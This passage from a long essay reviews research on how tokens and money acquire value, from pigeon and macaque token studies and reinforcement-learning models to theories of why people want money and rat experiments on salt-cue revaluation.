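In the last part of the study, the birds chose between two kinds of token at a time. They preferred food tokens to white ones, and white ones to water tokens. When the choice was between white and food tokens, the birds spent most of their white tokens on water, and when it was between white and water tokens, they spent most of them on food. So a white token was worth roughly as much as whatever the other token couldn't buy. The means account predicts this for money, but each pairing lasted for many sessions, so a bird could have relearned a stored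 value for white without planning. Andrade et al. (2017) still described research on generalised reinforcement as "in its infancy".

### What a held token is worth

Burk, Taswell and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Motivation to Earn Symbolic Reinforcers*, built a model that assigns a numerical value to each moment of a token task. Five macaques chose between two images on a screen by looking at one for half a second. Each block of 108 trials used four new images, worth +2, +1, −1 and −2 tokens. The chosen image changed the monkey's total by that amount on 75 per cent of trials and left it unchanged on the others. The total, shown as circles at the bottom of the screen, could not fall below zero. Every four to six trials, the circles disappeared one at a time, and each brought a drop of juice. The monkeys could not choose when this cash-out happened.

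The model describes every moment by four features:

- the number of tokens that the monkey holds, from 0 to 12
- the number of trials since the last cash-out, from 1 to 6
- the stage of the trial, such as looking at the central spot, seeing a particular pair of images, or waiting for the next trial (ten in all)
- the number of times that the monkey has seen this pair of images in the block, from 1 to 18

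Each combination is a *state*, so there are about 14,000 of them. The model gives every state a value u:

u(s) = the largest, over the available actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(j | s, a) × u(j) ]

As in the TD rule, r is the immediate reward (here, juice) and γ is the discount factor. The new term, p(j | s, a), is the probability that state j comes next if the monkey takes action a in state s. The sum adds up the values of the possible next states, each multiplied by its probability. The monkey gets juice only at cash-out, so r is 0 in every other state. The value of looking at the central spot or choosing an image comes entirely from the juice that may follow later.

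A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose that a monkey holds one token and cannot lose it, and that juice loses a tenth of its value for every trial of waiting, which is one discount step of 0.9 per trial. Cash-out is certain on trial six, so the token is worth 1 drop there. On trial five, cash-out comes half of the time, and otherwise the monkey waits one more trial:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.95

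On trial four, the chance of a cash-out is one in three:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.90 (approximately)

No cash-out is possible on the three trials before that, so a token's value falls by a tenth with each step back, to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 drops. The images get their value from the tokens. On trial four, an image that gives two tokens three times out of four is worth 0.75 × 2 × 0.90, or about 1.35 drops.

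The real model applies its discount to each stage of a trial and also counts the juice from future rounds. Burk and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.8 to 0.999, and 0.999 fitted best. At that rate, a token won at the start of a round is worth about 0.98 of a drop. The exact factor made little difference to their results, so the study provides little evidence about how steeply monkeys discount. Still, 0.999 implies much weaker discounting than Campbell and colleagues estimated in mice. At the mouse rate, a token won on the first trial of a round, at least six seconds before the juice, would be worth about 0.02 of a drop.

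The model's values can change even when the number of tokens stays the same. When the monkey holds tokens, the value rises as the cash-out approaches. When it holds none, the value rises until trial four and then falls, because a cash-out could then come that would bring no reward and restart the wait.

Burk and colleagues compared these values with three kinds of behaviour. When the value was higher, the monkeys were quicker to look at the central spot that starts a trial, quicker to choose an image once the pair appeared, and less likely to abandon the trial by looking away. They abandoned trials most often when both images cost tokens. This gained them nothing, since the same trial started again, and a planner built on the value equation would never do it. For each behaviour the group result had a p-value of 0.031, the lowest the test can produce with five animals, which means that all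 five monkeys went in the same direction.

The number of tokens was the most important feature, but not the only one. When the researchers averaged it out of the model, the link between value and behaviour weakened but did not disappear.

The monkeys were slowest to start a trial just after a cash-out, when they had received their juice and held no tokens. Burk and colleagues argue that if juice were the only reinforcer, the monkeys would have been fastest then, so the tokens themselves must have become motivating. The reaction times show that visible tokens affect how willing a monkey is to work, but they don't show whether the monkeys valued tokens for themselves. A monkey that wanted only juice, and understood that tokens meant juice, would also work harder with several tokens on the screen, and the model computes this kind of expectation.

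The model predicted the monkeys' choices no better than a much simpler one, a Rescorla–Wagner rule. The simpler model gives each image a value and moves it towards the number of tokens that the image has just brought, treating tokens as the reward, with no term for juice. Its predictions correlated with the choices at 0.990, against 0.987 for the larger model, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger model could hardly have done much better, because it takes its estimates of what the monkeys had learned about the images from the simpler one. For example, it assumed that after three viewings one monkey gave the best image a 24 per cent chance of bringing two tokens, and after 16 viewings a 52 per cent chance, when the true figure was 75 per cent. The larger model is still useful because it also covers behaviour between choices, which the simpler one does not.

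The model's main limit in explaining how tokens come to matter is that it is given the rules of the task from the start, including the link between token and juice. The computer goes through all the states about 100 times, recalculating each state's value from the values of its neighbours, until the values stop changing. The four monkeys, which came from an earlier study, had also learned the link long before, and it never changed. Burk and colleagues write that the mechanism by which value passes from juice to tokens "remains unclear". TD learning is one candidate, because it would arrive at similar values through experience, but they did not observe that learning in this experiment.

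Brain damage gives a further reason for doubt. Burk and colleagues report that earlier lesions of the lower striatum or the amygdala, where learning models usually locate much of the stored value, only slightly impaired monkeys on the token task. The lesions impaired them more when they had to notice that the better and worse options had swapped. Either other regions can carry the value of tokens, or monkeys that know a task well depend less on these two regions.

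### When tokens stop paying

The learning rule predicts that a token that no longer buys anything loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time the animal tries to spend it and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, that fraction is a tenth. If the token's stored value starts at 1, it falls to 0.9 after one failure, 0.81 after two, and 0.9ⁿ after n. After 20 failures it is about 0.12.

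An image that the animal has learned to choose because it leads to the token loses value more slowly, like the cue before the delay in the earlier example. If both start at 1 and waiting costs nothing, the rule gives these figures:

| Unbacked exposures | Value of the token | Value of the image that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
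| 40 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Under this rule, how much value a token loses depends on the number of failed exchanges. A token left in a drawer for years keeps all its value because nobody has expected a reward for it and been disappointed.

Behaviour maintained by tokens is subject to *extinction*, the loss of a learned response after the reward stops. Schools and clinics run token economies, in which people earn tokens for agreed behaviour. Thrailkill (2013), in *Token Reinforcement and Resistance to Change*, notes that these reduce problem behaviour but that the gains commonly deteriorate once the programme ends. Early laboratory researchers often tested conditioned reinforcers after the food had stopped, and Hackenberg's review reports weak and short-lived effects. In the 1950s, Roger Kelleher kept chimpanzees working for long periods by continuing to let them exchange tokens for food. *Function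 matters*, a review of research on clicker training, likewise warns that the click may lose its effect if food stops following it altogether.

All this broadly agrees with the rule, but the details fit less well. With a fixed learning rate, each unrewarded trial reduces every value by the same fraction, so strong and weak habits should fade in proportion. In *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement* (2008), pigeons learned to peck in two situations, one rewarded with eight seconds of food and the other with two. When the food stopped, pecking persisted more in the eight-second situation. Researchers usually measure persistence relative to each bird's earlier pecking rate, and by that measure the simple rule predicts no difference.

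Occasional reward causes similar trouble. If a token brings a reward half the time, the rule settles on a value of about 0.5. Yet *Function matters* suggests that intermittent schedules are likely to make a click more effective, and some zoo trainers deliberately give the click without food after some responses. One likely reason intermittent schedules work is that an animal used to occasional failure takes longer to notice that rewards have stopped for good. Noticing this requires some estimate of whether the situation has changed, which a single stored number does not contain. Animals also often recover an extinguished response after a rest, so extinction cannot simply erase the value.

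One experiment with rats shows the predicted lag between a cue and the source of its value. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes how rats learned that one cue meant a shock, and then that a second cue meant the first. The experimenters presented the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second. On the stored-value account, the second cue kept the value it had gained from the first because the rats had not met the two together since the shocks stopped.

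### Strengthening or signalling

Animals will work for tokens that they can spend, but psychologists disagree about why. On the traditional view, which Thrailkill sets out, a token is a conditioned reinforcer, so it strengthens the behaviour that earns it. The psychologist Timothy Shahan has argued that such stimuli may only signal where reward is to be found, much as drivers follow signs to a petrol station without wanting the signs. Laboratory tokens support the view of money as a means if Shahan is right, and the view of money as stored value if the traditional account is right.

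The pigeons saved fewer tokens when the lamps were dark, which fits the signalling view. They could see from the lit lamps that they had something to spend, and DeFulio and colleagues take the result as evidence that tokens guide behaviour as signals. The birds were also slower to start earning, when they had no tokens, than to start an exchange, when at least one lamp was lit.

Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, tested the signalling view by making a signal useless. Two monkeys first saw a cue that showed whether the chance of juice on that trial was 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Three blank shapes then appeared, one of which hid a second cue that showed for certain whether juice was coming. The monkeys could uncover a shape by holding their gaze on it for 300 milliseconds, or do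 nothing. Their choice did not change whether or when the juice came.

The monkeys searched the shapes for the hidden cue most after the 50 per cent cue, when they did not yet know whether juice would come. They also searched much more after the 100 per cent cue than after the 0 per cent cue, though in both cases they had nothing left to learn and should have ignored the shapes if they wanted only information. Their licking showed that they already expected the juice after the 100 per cent cue, whether or not they found the hidden one. Daddaoua and colleagues conclude that the monkeys wanted both to reduce their uncertainty and to see a cue that went with reward.

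The effect differed greatly in size between the two monkeys. After the 100 per cent cue, one declined to search on 12 per cent of trials and the other on 63 per cent. A good sign did attract the monkeys, but often not strongly enough for the second to make the few eye movements that searching took.

A stronger test changes the value of the food itself. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, they pressed it. If the cue had mattered only as a sign of sugar, the rats should not have worked for it once they had been put off sugar. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

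The result is hard to explain on a pure signalling view. A defender of that view could reply that the cue still signalled food in general, not just that sugar, or that it revived the rats' earlier excitement. The test also showed only that the cue kept motivating the rats for a while without support, as the stored-value account predicts, not that it would do so indefinitely.

Cues further removed from the food may depend even less on its value. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla that Rigoli also reviews, animals learned that a visual cue signaled food, and then that a tone signaled the visual cue. After Rescorla made the food less attractive, they stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli takes this to mean that the visual cue was both a means and something wanted for itself, while the tone was no longer a means to anything. But Rescorla measured the animals'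 reactions to the tone, and nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to hear it after the food becomes less attractive.

Together these experiments make it unlikely that learned cues only ever work as signposts. They don't settle whether tokens do, because the rats worked for a brief visual cue that they could neither keep nor spend. As long as a token still buys something, a monkey that plans ahead and one that relies on the token's stored value will behave the same way.

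### Learning a token's value by watching

Most animals in these studies learned about tokens by exchanging them for food and tasting it. In *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, for instance, capuchins got a piece of a particular food each time they put a particular kind of token in the experimenter's hand. Bevacqua, Cerasti and colleagues (2013), in *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward*, tested whether monkeys could learn what tokens were worth without this direct experience.

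Two macaques first learned, over five or six days, that only one object in any set of small objects would earn a piece of apple. Then, in each session, they watched one person hand objects from a new set to another person. The first person received a bit of apple for the valuable object and ate it, but received nothing for the others. Less than a minute later, the monkeys could hand over an object themselves. Their first choice in each session is the best test of what they learned by watching, because they had not yet received anything for any of the objects.

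With three objects, each monkey chose the valuable one first in 16 of 31 sessions, or 52 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. With two objects, one monkey chose it in 34 of 50 sessions and the other in 40, where guessing would give 25. The person usually handled the valuable object three times and the worthless one once, so the monkeys might have chosen whichever object had drawn more of their attention. To test this, Bevacqua and colleagues ran 30 more sessions with one of the monkeys, showing both objects equally often, and it chose correctly in 27.

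In an earlier study by Brosnan and de Waal, capuchins learned token values by watching other capuchins but not by watching people. Bevacqua and colleagues think this is because the people in that study did not eat the food. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by repeating their own task with a person who left the apple uneaten.

The monkeys' later choices were also less consistent than expected if they were acting on a learned value. When one monkey's first choice between two objects was correct and earned it apple, it repeated that choice only 16 times out of 33. Bevacqua and colleagues attributed this to curiosity about the other object. If so, a single choice is a poor measure of how much a monkey values a token.

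Even so, an object had some influence on the monkeys' choices before it had brought them any food. Stored value could explain this if the sight of apple already had value, because the object came just before that sight, as in second-order conditioning. The monkeys could equally have learned that the object gets apple, and chosen it because they wanted apple, without the object itself gaining value. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could let the monkeys watch the object being paired with apple, then make them stop wanting apple, and see whether they still reached for the object.

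## People who want money

A monkey needs many exchanges to learn what a token buys, while a person can learn it from one sentence. People can also spend money on almost anything at any time, and many now see it mostly as a number on a screen. An account of how a token gains value from the juice it buys may therefore explain only part of why people want money.

In 2006 the psychologists Lea and Webley described the desire for money as a biological puzzle in *Money as tool, money as drug*. Money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved an instinct for it, yet people from cultures without money take to it quickly. They concluded that money must draw its appeal from older motives, either by serving them or by imitating whatever normally satisfies them.

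### Tool or drug

Tool Theory, Lea and Webley's name for the means account, holds that people want money only for what it can get them. Its uses can include showing off and protection against hard times as well as shopping. Drug Theory holds that money affects the brain as some natural reward would, without bringing the benefit for which the response evolved. Similarly, saccharin tastes sweet but provides no sugar, and male grayling butterflies court cardboard discs. Erotic writing arouses readers although nobody is born responding to print. Lea and Webley call it a "cognitive drug" because its effect depends on what the reader understands, and they think money is one too.

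Lea and Webley's category of Drug Theory covers both the stored-value account and the inborn-signal account. They class Skinner's theory of generalised reinforcers as a Drug Theory because in it tokens gain their power merely by being associated with goods. They add that a cognitive psychologist would see the same token as a tool, a means to an end. Their own version relies on inborn motives. They suggest that money stimulates an instinct for exchanging favours, even when no worthwhile exchange is on offer, and another for playing with small objects.

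Their evidence is that people treat money in many odd ways. People respond partly to the face value of a sum rather than to what it will buy, so a 3 per cent pay rise can please them even when prices have risen by 5 per cent. Young adults in Britain thought money an unsuitable present for their mothers, although a mother could spend it on exactly what she wanted. When a coin replaced the British pound note in 1983, the press was hostile, and an experiment found that people spent the coins faster than the notes.

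Most of these findings have other explanations. Adjusting for inflation takes effort, so a planner might use the face value as a shortcut. In a commentary printed with the article, David Booth pointed out that a present is supposed to show some thought about the recipient, and cash does not. The rule about mothers would then be evidence about presents, with very little bearing on money.

Among the commentators who accepted that money has value beyond its uses, George Ainslie made perhaps the strongest case, without assuming an instinct for trade or play. He argued that people soon tire of pleasant feelings they can give themselves at will, so they tie those feelings to events that are rare and hard to fake. Money works well for this because so many people compete for it. Ainslie knew drivers who were tempted to go farther for cheaper petrol than the savings justified, just to feel that they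 had won. He also noted that gambling for money is more exciting than gambling for points, even when people gamble purely for fun.

On this view, an income that becomes fully predictable should lose its emotional value even though it buys as much as before. TD learning makes a similar prediction, because pay that arrives exactly as expected produces no reward prediction error. Feeling little on payday is therefore compatible with both theories.

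Other commentators thought that Drug Theory explained too little. Ralf-Peter Behrendt argued that people can exchange money for social status, so wanting it for status is still wanting it as a tool. Gordon Burghardt recalled a professor who saw cars purely as transport but bought his wife a Mercedes convertible, which she loved to drive with the top down. If any pleasure beyond usefulness makes something a drug, then cars, clothes and most meals are drugs. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) similarly objects that the distinction between tools and drugs separates too few cases to be useful, but adds that problem gamblers seem to resemble drug addicts literally. In their reply, *Money* (2006), Lea and Webley still held that money is both a tool and a drug.

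The objections to the metaphor are fair, but it still raises the useful question of whether the desire for money changes when what money can be used for changes. None of the oddities above tests this directly.

### Learning to accept a costly good

Economists also ask why anyone accepts something they can't use as payment. In *Contrasting temporal difference and opportunity cost reinforcement learning in an empirical money-emergence paradigm*, Lefebvre, Nioche and colleagues (2018) studied how people learn to do this. Their task came from an economic model by Kiyotaki and Wright in which one good comes to serve as money.

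Each of 53 participants traded for 200 rounds in a market with 480 computer-controlled traders. The three goods were coloured cyan, yellow and magenta. Participants earned 100 points whenever they got cyan, which they consumed at once, and the computer then gave them a new unit of yellow. Some of the other traders wanted yellow and produced magenta, and others wanted magenta and produced cyan. So at the start, no two traders each had what the other wanted.

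Traders could hold only one good at a time and paid to store it each round. The rewards in the researchers' models imply that storage cost 4 points for yellow and 9 for magenta. Each round, the computer paired the participant with a random trader, and the participant accepted or refused a swap. A participant who swapped yellow for magenta paid more to store a good they could not consume.

Accepting magenta was still the better strategy. The traders who wanted magenta always held cyan, so a participant with magenta could get cyan in about one round in three. A participant with yellow had to meet a trader who wanted yellow and also held cyan, which happens in about one round in five if the market settles down under the programmed rules. After storage costs, accepting magenta at every chance earns roughly 18 points a round, compared with roughly 15.5 for always refusing it.

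Lefebvre and colleagues fitted two learning models to the participants' choices. The simpler one was Q-learning, a form of TD learning that stores a value for each action in each situation:

δ = r + γ × (value of the best action in the next round) − value of the action just taken

With 100 points counted as 1, the learner starts by valuing refusing magenta at −0.04 and accepting it at −0.09, which are the storage costs. It will therefore usually refuse. But its choices are partly random, so it eventually accepts magenta and swaps it for cyan, and the value of cyan then raises its estimate of the value of accepting magenta.

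The other model learns from trades that it could have made. Suppose that a participant with yellow meets a trader who holds cyan and wants magenta. The trade fails and the participant pays 4 points for storage, whereas with magenta the same meeting would have brought 96 points. The model subtracts this missed reward, the *opportunity cost*, when it updates the value of holding yellow:

error = −0.04 − 0.96 − V(yellow)

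If yellow starts at −0.04, one missed trade produces an error of −0.96. With a learning rate of 0.21 for missed trades, yellow's value falls to about −0.24, below magenta's −0.09. The learner then prefers magenta, which it has never held.

Participants accepted magenta on 39 per cent of their chances, where the economic theory predicted 100 per cent. This average combines two groups whose behaviour changed in opposite directions. Those who accepted magenta more than half of the time went from 43 per cent at their first chance to 86 per cent at their last, while the others went from 34 per cent to 9. The first group accepted it 77 per cent of the time overall; the opportunity-cost model predicted 76 per cent and Q-learning predicted 67. The groups differed clearly in how much they learned from missed trades, with average learning rates of 0.21 and 0.05, but not reliably in how much they learned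 from actual outcomes.

The opportunity-cost model's advantage was small across all trials and came mainly from choices about magenta. Lefebvre and colleagues allow that some people may learn in both ways. They also place the winning model between model-free and model-based learning, because it uses information about which trades the other good would have made possible. So even in this simple market, value did not seem to reach the medium of exchange only by passing backwards from the reward.

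Magenta was already circulating among the computer-controlled traders, so the participants did not invent money. It also stayed useful throughout, so a participant who had come to like it for its own sake would have behaved just like one who wanted only cyan.

### Money in the brain scanner

Lefebvre and colleagues suggest scanning people during this task to see whether the brain's response to the medium of exchange comes to overlap with its response to the good they consume. They cite a 2009 study by Valentin and O'Doherty, which found overlapping prediction errors for juice and ordinary money in the upper part of the striatum while people learned which actions brought them. In 2011 Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty found that expecting juice and expecting money produced overlapping responses in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The economist Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde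 likewise says in *Money and Neuroeconomics* (2016) that money activates some of the same areas as sex, drugs and other primary rewards.

Such overlaps would appear on any of the three accounts, so they do not prove that money has become a reward in its own right, though people often read them that way. If a region represents how good an outcome is expected to be, it should respond to money whether the expectation comes from a stored value, an inborn signal or a plan to buy lunch. In Daw and colleagues' gambling study, model-based predictions affected the striatum too. A scanner also averages over very large numbers of neurons, so separate groups of cells for juice and money could look like one patch.

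Brain scans of people responding to money are hard to interpret, as scans of hungry people show. In a commentary on Lea and Webley's article, Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe described scans of people who craved food after skipping a meal or two. The dopamine system and the cortex above the eyes became more active in these people, much as in addicts waiting for a drug, while the hypothalamus became more active in people who had fasted for 36 hours. If the brain's response to food after a missed meal resembles craving for a drug, a similar response to money is weak evidence about whether money is a primary or a learned reward.

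Lea and Webley put more weight on an experiment by McClure and colleagues, in which the prospect of immediate money engaged brain areas associated with immediate rather than delayed reward. The "money" was a voucher for an online bookshop, and the books took days to arrive. Lea and Webley argue that, under Tool Theory, the brain should have treated the voucher as a delayed reward. Simple TD learning also has trouble explaining the result, because at either of the discount rates estimated in mice, a book that arrives days later would give the voucher effectively no value.

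The voucher must have gained its appeal some other way, perhaps through a lifetime of dealing with money or because the participants were pleased to win. Ainslie thought that they enjoyed winning the prize right away, whatever they later did with it. The result makes a pure step-by-step calculation from the book unlikely, but a planner who considers a purchase settled once the voucher is in hand might also respond immediately. A scan comparing valid money with money that the participants know is worthless would be more decisive.

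### A chip worth ten dollars

Suppose an experimenter hands someone a plastic chip and says the cashier will pay ten dollars for it. In the simplest model-free account, the chip's stored value is 0 until the person has cashed some chips in. In a model-based account, the person wants the chip immediately because they have been told what it leads to. People do want it immediately, and most experiments that pay people in points depend on this. In the trading task, the points from 20 consecutive rounds set each participant's chance of winning an extra ten euros. Lefebvre and colleagues gave their models starting values taken from the instructions, instead of making them learn what cyan was worth, because the participants had already been told.

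The stored-value account can survive if the value belongs to an idea and not to the physical chip. Suppose that the brain estimates value by adding up weights for the features of whatever the person is thinking about:

V = w(plastic disc) × x(plastic disc) + w(ten dollars) × x(ten dollars)

Each x is 1 if the feature is part of the thought and 0 if it isn't. Years of shopping have set the weight for "ten dollars" at, say, 10, and the weight for "plastic disc" is 0. Before the experimenter speaks, V is 0. Afterwards the person thinks of the chip as ten dollars, so V rises to 10, although no weight has changed.

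This repair needs the world model, a learned store of concepts, to connect the chip to dollars before the stored value can apply. It also fits Byrnes's proposal that the brain's learned predictors assess thoughts rather than objects. But it explains the chip's value only by assuming that "ten dollars" already has stored value, which is the point in dispute. A planner could get the same value of 10 by working out what ten dollars would buy.

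### Saving without a purpose

A planner who foresees no further use for money should stop caring about it, but a stored value can last longer. A miser seldom spends, so the fortune, like the token left in a drawer, keeps whatever value it had. This could explain why misers go on wanting money, but not why their desire would grow, as Mill thought it did.

There is little evidence that people keep saving money when it has no further use to them. Lea and Webley review clinical and questionnaire studies that link miserliness and hoarding to obsessive-compulsive disorder, but they find little academic support for a general addiction to money. They cite no experiment in which people went on accumulating money after it had stopped being useful. Ordinary savers don't provide a clean test either, because they don't know how long they will live or what will go wrong. Siegfried Dewitte, another commentator,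 suggested that money protects people from having to depend on others. If so, a large unspent fortune is useful every day, and the rich saver is still planning ahead.

Booth and Paul Bouissac suggested an inborn drive to hoard as an explanation. Many animals store far more food than they need, and laboratory rats will hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac cited a study by Anderson and colleagues of patients who began to collect things compulsively after damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Anderson's team proposed that the drive to collect arises mainly in structures beneath the cortex and that the damaged region normally restrains it.

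This proposal is more specific than most about inborn signals, because it identifies roughly where the drive arises and what releases it. But it has not been tied to money. The patients collected objects, and money in a bank account can't be piled up. Booth answers that a miser can go through his fortune in his head, but this requires an inborn drive to respond to a learned idea. Every inborn-signal account still has to explain how that might happen. One test would be whether people who hoard objects also tend to keep adding to savings they will never use, after controlling for income and anxiety about the future.

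### Cancelled money

When notes are cancelled, the means account predicts that people will lose interest in them suddenly, while the stored-value account predicts a lag. According to Lea and Webley, people mostly behave like planners, abruptly losing interest in a currency when political or economic change destroys its value. After the rouble collapsed at the end of the Soviet Union, many parts of the Russian economy returned to barter. People in Central Europe, who could more easily get dollars and Deutschmarks, used those, because they still wanted money even though they had lost confidence in one currency.

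Lea and Webley add that the loss of interest is rarely complete, and mention people who keep outdated notes for no good reason. These are anecdotes, and someone may keep an old note as a souvenir. They also describe Lea's 1981 finding that people remembered old British coins as larger than the identical coins under their newer decimal names, after ten years of rapid inflation had reduced their value. Adrian Furnham found something similar for an obsolete pound note. A coin's old worth had evidently left some trace in memory. But remembering a coin as large is different from wanting it, and these studies didn't give people a chance to work for the old money.

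Other research suggests that the brain registers early whether a coin is valid. *Has Money Transformed Our Brains?* (Bourgeois-Gironde, 2021) describes seemingly fast and automatic processing of a coin's validity in the posterior fusiform gyrus, a region involved in visual recognition. In an article for the website Serious Science, Bourgeois-Gironde says that a 2011 study with Catherine Tallon-Baudry and Florent Meyniel showed the visual system treating the conventional side of money much as it treats foods and faces. If people register that a coin is void as soon as they see it, its old appeal may have little time to act. But these findings concern recognition, and a person might recognise a void coin instantly and still feel slightly drawn to it.

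The sum of weights in the ten-dollar chip example also explains the sudden loss of value. Once the person thinks "void", the feature "ten dollars" drops out of the thought and V falls to 0, though its weight is intact and still applies to other currencies. A small weight on the look of the old note could explain any lingering attachment. This version of the stored-value account predicts almost everything the means account does. Only a change in what money in general can do would distinguish them. Such changes are rare outside prisons, sieges and shipwrecks, and researchers can't easily arrange them.

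A laboratory version might still be possible. People could earn credits for weeks, exchange them for food and entertainment, and then learn that the credits had become permanently worthless. The experimenter would then offer them two equally easy tasks, only one of which still earned credits. If they had valued the credits only as a means to those goods, they should show no preference. If they preferred the task that earned credits, and the preference faded with practice, that would be much better evidence for stored value than any attachment to old banknotes.

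### Means that turn into ends

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the name *functional autonomy* to motives that grow out of older ones and then continue without them. Lea and Webley offer money as a good example. Byrnes's theory suggests how this might happen. He makes the stronger claim that the brain's algorithms have no deep division between instrumental preferences, for things that have been useful, and final preferences, for things wanted for themselves.

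Byrnes gives the example of his first smartphone. At first he took it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. The thought of taking out the phone and then checking Twitter appealed to him only because of its second part. In his theory, when a reward signal arrives, the thought active at that moment gets the credit, including the part about the phone. After enough repetitions, the idea of taking out the phone had become attractive by itself, and he found himself doing it with no idea why.

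In the same way, someone who often thinks "earn this, then buy that" would come to find the thought of earning money attractive. Byrnes holds that the Steering Subsystem approves a thought by the same computation whether the thought gained its appeal as a means or as an end. The brain therefore need not record which it was. This might explain why people hesitate when asked whether they want money for itself.

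Byrnes's phone example is an observation about himself, and it could be an ordinary habit. After long training, rats press a lever for food they no longer want, and this can be explained without supposing that they want to press levers. Unlike a habit, a want leads people to look for new ways of getting the thing. People do that with money, but as long as money is useful, so would a planner that valued it only for what it buys.

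The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire makes the distinction that Byrnes thinks is missing. Roughly, wanting something for its own sake means that the brain treats getting it as a reward, that is, the representation of getting it drives the brain's learning signal. Feeling pleased and being moved to act are normal effects of the desire but do not define it. A person could then be wrong about whether they want money for its own sake, because that depends on how their brain's reward system is connected.

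In the TD equation, money could contribute to r, the reward, or only to V, the estimate of reward to come. The learning signal δ adds the two together, so, as Byrnes points out, they can have exactly the same effect at any single moment, but their effects differ over time. If money contributes only to V, repeated failures to buy anything will eventually wear its value away. If it has come to contribute to r, each new sum will keep teaching the person to seek more, even when there is nothing left to buy. The songbird recordings show that a learned pattern can enter a reward signal, but nobody has shown that money does the same in people.

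## Salt-starved rats that want a salt signal they had avoided

Wolfe's chimpanzees had used their chips both when hungry and when thirsty, so they couldn't show how an animal treats a learned cue when it feels a need for the first time. Most laboratory rats have never been short of sodium, because their food contains plenty of salt. Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but they like it when they are short of sodium.

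A *revaluation* is a change in a cue's value caused by a change in the body's needs, without new training on the cue. The question is whether a cue for disgusting salt would become attractive as soon as the animal needed salt, before it tasted salt again.

### The lever that changed overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. When one lever came out, with its own sound, a tube squirted salt solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water. Nothing followed the third. Pressing the levers did not affect the squirts.

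After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever and mostly ignored the third lever. One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that together mimic the brain's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

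The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever came out. Over 80 per cent of the rats also licked their lips or paws near the end of the lever's presentations, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

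Later the same day, the researchers brought back the salt squirts. The rats now showed 40 times as many signs of enjoying the salt as on any previous day, and less than half as many signs of disgust. Yet they did not approach the lever any more than they had before the squirts returned. After several days with free access to salt, when the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost its appeal and partly repelled them again. If its appeal had come from a stored value, the lever should have stayed attractive, because the last strong salt to follow it had tasted good.

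Robinson and Berridge allow that training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever can be worth approaching. That could explain why the rats nibbled the salt lever instead of showing their interest some other way, but not why they chose that lever and left the third alone.

In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. Rats that encountered the salt lever while short of sodium had about 1,700 per cent more Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens than untreated rats, and over 450 per cent more in the midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons. Sodium shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer places. Some comparisons involved only seven rats. No group encountered the lever with normal sodium levels, so the Fos results can't show the effect of the lever alone.

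An earlier experiment from the same laboratory partly fills this gap. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the accumbens's output. The cues were tones, which a rat can't approach or nibble. When the rats' sodium levels were normal, the neurons responded strongly to the sugar tone but not to the salt tone. After the drugs, and before the rats had tasted salt again, the neurons responded at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone.

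### Why one stored value is not enough

Suppose the salt squirt has a value of −1 and, ignoring discounting, TD learning has brought the lever's stored value down to −1. The drugs do not change the stored value, because TD learning updates it only when the rat meets the lever and experiences what follows. At the first test, the lever's value is therefore still −1, and TD learning predicts that the rat will retreat.

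Seeing the lever without salt would not help much either. The first showing produces an error of 0 − (−1) = 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the lever's value rises to −0.5, then to −0.25, and continues towards 0 without becoming positive. For the value to become positive, the model's rat would have to taste the salt and find it good, which the real rats did not need to do. If the salt were now worth +1, the first taste would raise the lever's value from −1 to 0, and the second would raise it to 0.5.

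One fix is to treat the body's condition as part of the situation, so that "lever when short of sodium" has its own stored value. But the rats had never been in that situation, so its value would still be at its starting point, perhaps 0, and they would have responded to the salt lever as they did to the one that signaled nothing.

Planning with a world model does not automatically solve the problem either. A rat that knows the lever leads to salt, and remembers that salt was disgusting, will expect something disgusting. To want the lever, it must predict the salt separately from how unpleasant salt used to be, and then judge the salt by how much it needs salt now.

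### Separate predictions, weighted by need

The simplest model that does this stores several predictions for each cue, one for each kind of reward, and lets the body's state decide how much each kind counts:

worth of cue = w(salt) × predicted salt + w(sugar) × predicted sugar

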